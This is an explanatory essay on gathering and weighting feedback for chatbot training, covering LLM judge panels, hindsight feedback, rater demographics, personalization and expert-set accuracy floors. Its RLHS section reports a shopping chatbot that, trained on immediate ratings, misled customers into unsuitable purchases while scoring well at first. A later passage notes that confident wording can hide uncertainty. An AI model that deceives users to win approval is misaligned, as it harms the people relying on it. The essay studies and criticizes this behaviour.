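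A few accurate judges can outperform a larger, more diverse group, provided that someone knows which judges are accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors were no more independent than those of weaker judges, with a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 judges with more varied errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that the best single judge outperformed a panel of nine.

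Some methods try to separate quality from shared bias. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality and hidden factors that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for longer answers. On one dataset, this reduced error by 26.8% compared with majority voting, but by only 9% compared with simple averaging. The method normally assumes that quality is the strongest pattern the judges share. If a preference for friendly answers is stronger, the method will treat that preference as quality. *JABER* (2026) instead keeps both quality and shared bias as possible explanations for the judges' agreement while new judgments come in.

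The more dependable remedy is a small set of answers that trusted people have checked. If a judge gets 80 of 100 such cases right, its true accuracy is probably within about eight points of 80%. Zhao and colleagues suggest human-rated examples as a fallback, and Hossain and colleagues used 100 per dataset to choose between voting methods. Their procedure chose a plain majority vote on each of eight datasets of factual claims, so elaborate corrections aren't always necessary. Checked examples reduce experts' work, but the company still has to decide whose answers count as correct.

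### Asking users once they know the result

Users can also judge a chatbot's answer better if they wait to see its consequences. Someone who relied on an answer about Reno in a bet will rate it differently after losing. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback given with hindsight produces a better chatbot.

Researchers built a shopping assistant that could see the products' features, while the customer could not. They trained one version on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. For the other, a language model simulated what the customer bought and whether it met their needs before the customer gave a rating. The simulated outcome depended on the real product, so the chatbot couldn't improve it with false promises. A language model also played the customers who gave the training feedback, which is an important simplification.

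The team then recruited 200 people. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talked to one of the two chatbots before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
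| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit scale scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1. The first ratings did not reveal the difference, and a company that collected only those ratings would have had a slight reason to prefer the chatbot that misled its customers.

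The shopping test was unusually well suited to hindsight, because each customer had one clear requirement and learned at once whether the product met it. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and other events will affect the outcome. For purchases, repairs and bookings, though, asking users again a week later seems easy and likely to help.

### Recording who the raters are

Mass preference data is easier to interpret when the company knows whose preferences it contains. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of preference comparisons by people in five countries, and compared it with the earlier PRISM dataset. Scale AI has also published such information about the users of its SEAL Showdown leaderboard.

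| | Who takes part | Language |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people, including samples from the US and UK balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 99% of comparisons in English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people, including balanced samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 34% of comparisons in English |
| SEAL Showdown | Verified users with a median age of 31, of whom 89% have a college degree | 65% of prompts in English |

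With such records, analysts can correct for a lopsided sample. Suppose that 90% of voters have degrees, and that 60% of them prefer one chatbot, compared with 40% of the other voters. The chatbot wins 58% of the votes. In a population where only 40% have degrees, it would win 48% and lose. The correction works only if the few voters without degrees have similar preferences to other people without degrees, and they may not, since they chose to test chatbots.

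Scale AI also reports that only 12% of Showdown's prompts concern coding. Users who made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95% of the total, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking.

Even a perfectly representative group can choose only from the answers on offer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that their values varied far more than those of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. For instance, some people struggling with a loss want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one. When the team drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

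Training models toward a particular set of values gave results close to chance with the usual answers, but succeeded roughly 70% to 90% of the time with the more varied ones. These results show that adding voters can't reveal a preference for an answer that no voter sees. A language model judged success, so the figures don't measure how satisfied people would be.

### Personal style with fixed standards

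If people want different things, a company doesn't have to give everyone the majority's choice. It could let each user set tone and format while holding every answer to the same standard of accuracy and safety. For user $u$, the chatbot would choose the answer $y$ that maximizes

$$t_u \cdot f(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad e(y) \ge c,$$

where $f(y)$ lists the answer's style features, $t_u$ holds the user's tastes, and $e(y)$ is an expert score. The floor $c$ is the same for everyone.

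Movva and colleagues, whose method finds the features that win votes, tested a limited form of personalization on Community Alignment. The feature people disagreed about most was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The team personalized only this feature, leaving out political and other value-laden ones to avoid creating echo chambers. After learning from 16 of a person's conversations, the model predicted their other choices up to 1.1% better, which is a small gain, but from adjusting only one harmless feature.

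*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives a larger figure, based on 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. It estimates that about 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables, even though the average user likes both. The paper then simulates users with these tastes and predicts how often each would prefer a personalized choice to an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

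| What the system does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks from ten models' answers, knowing only the prompt | 54% |
| Does the same after learning the user's tastes from 40 votes | 60% |
| Does the same with full knowledge of the user's tastes | 65% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's style preferences | 68% |

The last figure comes from a smaller set of 100 prompts. No one voted on these personalized answers, and the predictions assume that a user's tastes stay the same across prompts. Still, the predictions suggest that a few plain instructions can achieve as much as switching between ten models.

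The same estimates show why a floor is necessary. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. If two answers are alike except that one scores 10 and the other 7, a typical user picks the more accurate one only 57% of the time. An estimated 16% of users give accuracy no weight at all, though some of that may reflect scoring errors by the language model. A system that chose answers solely by those users' tastes would ignore whether the answers were true. When given users' tastes, Fradkin and colleagues' system chose models with an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

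### Where does style end?

Dividing the work this way assumes that people can tell style from substance, and they often can't. In Fradkin and colleagues' study, links accounted for 42% of the benefit of giving Gemini a user's preferences. A link adds value in their model whether or not it works. A user may like links for how they look, but a link is also a claim that evidence exists.

Users also differ over whether they prefer tentative or assertive wording. If a chatbot is 70% sure that a mushroom is edible, changing "probably edible" to "edible" would please a user who likes a confident tone but could lead them to eat a poisonous one. Shortening an answer can do similar harm if it removes a warning. Whether a reply to a grieving person is religious or secular could be seen as a choice of tone or as a claim about the world.

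A workable test is whether readers of both versions of an answer would form the same beliefs, with the same confidence, and have the same grounds for action. Switching between paragraphs and bullets usually passes, as do most changes in warmth, but removing "probably" fails because it changes how confident readers will be. Specialists could apply this test to a sample of personalized answers, much as they check facts now. It won't resolve every dispute, because deciding which facts a reader needs is partly a value judgment, but it would stop a company from classifying a misleading answer as a matter of taste.

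### Which experts should set the floor?

Which experts a company should choose depends on what the floor protects. Cardiologists are a good choice for claims about heart drugs, and people who study fraud are a good choice for requests that might help a scammer. Credentials are only a rough guide, so the company should also test its experts on cases with known outcomes where these exist. It should publish who they are for the same reason it should record who its voters are. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities, and a company that chooses its own experts can choose ones who share the company's priorities.

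An average score can hide a dispute among experts. Answer B's score of 0.7 could mean that all ten experts found it fairly good, or that seven fully approved of it and three thought it dangerous. A company has to decide how many objections are enough to block an answer.

Suppose that each of five experts catches a dangerous answer half the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, blocking an answer whenever anyone objects stops 97% of the dangerous answers but also 41% of the harmless ones. Requiring three objections stops only half of the dangerous answers and about 1% of the harmless ones. Blocking on a single objection makes sense for instructions that could kill many people but would be a poor rule for recipes. The experts' scores don't determine which requests between these extremes need the stricter rule.

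A chatbot can address some disagreements among experts. If physicians disagree because they don't know a patient's age, it can ask. If they disagree because the evidence is unsettled, it can explain that, and a good rubric would reward the explanation instead of requiring one side's conclusion.

Expertise can't settle a dispute about values. A surgeon can estimate the chance that an operation will relieve someone's pain, but the patient has to decide whether that chance is worth a month in bed. The floor should cover the surgeon's estimate and leave the decision to the patient. If the choice could harm other people, the limits should come from law or a public process that includes them.

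Latham and Moharrami's original version, which sets a minimum for a group of people, could help when following the majority's taste would serve a minority badly. A company might require that religious users find the chatbot's replies to grief at least acceptable, even if most users prefer secular ones. The company would have to justify the minimum and identify the group fairly. The method also requires at least one possible chatbot that would exceed the minimum. If two groups demand that the chatbot endorse opposite sides of a moral question, no single default will satisfy both. The company can then give the groups different answers or have the chatbot explain both positions without taking either, but it can't decide between these options by collecting more ratings.
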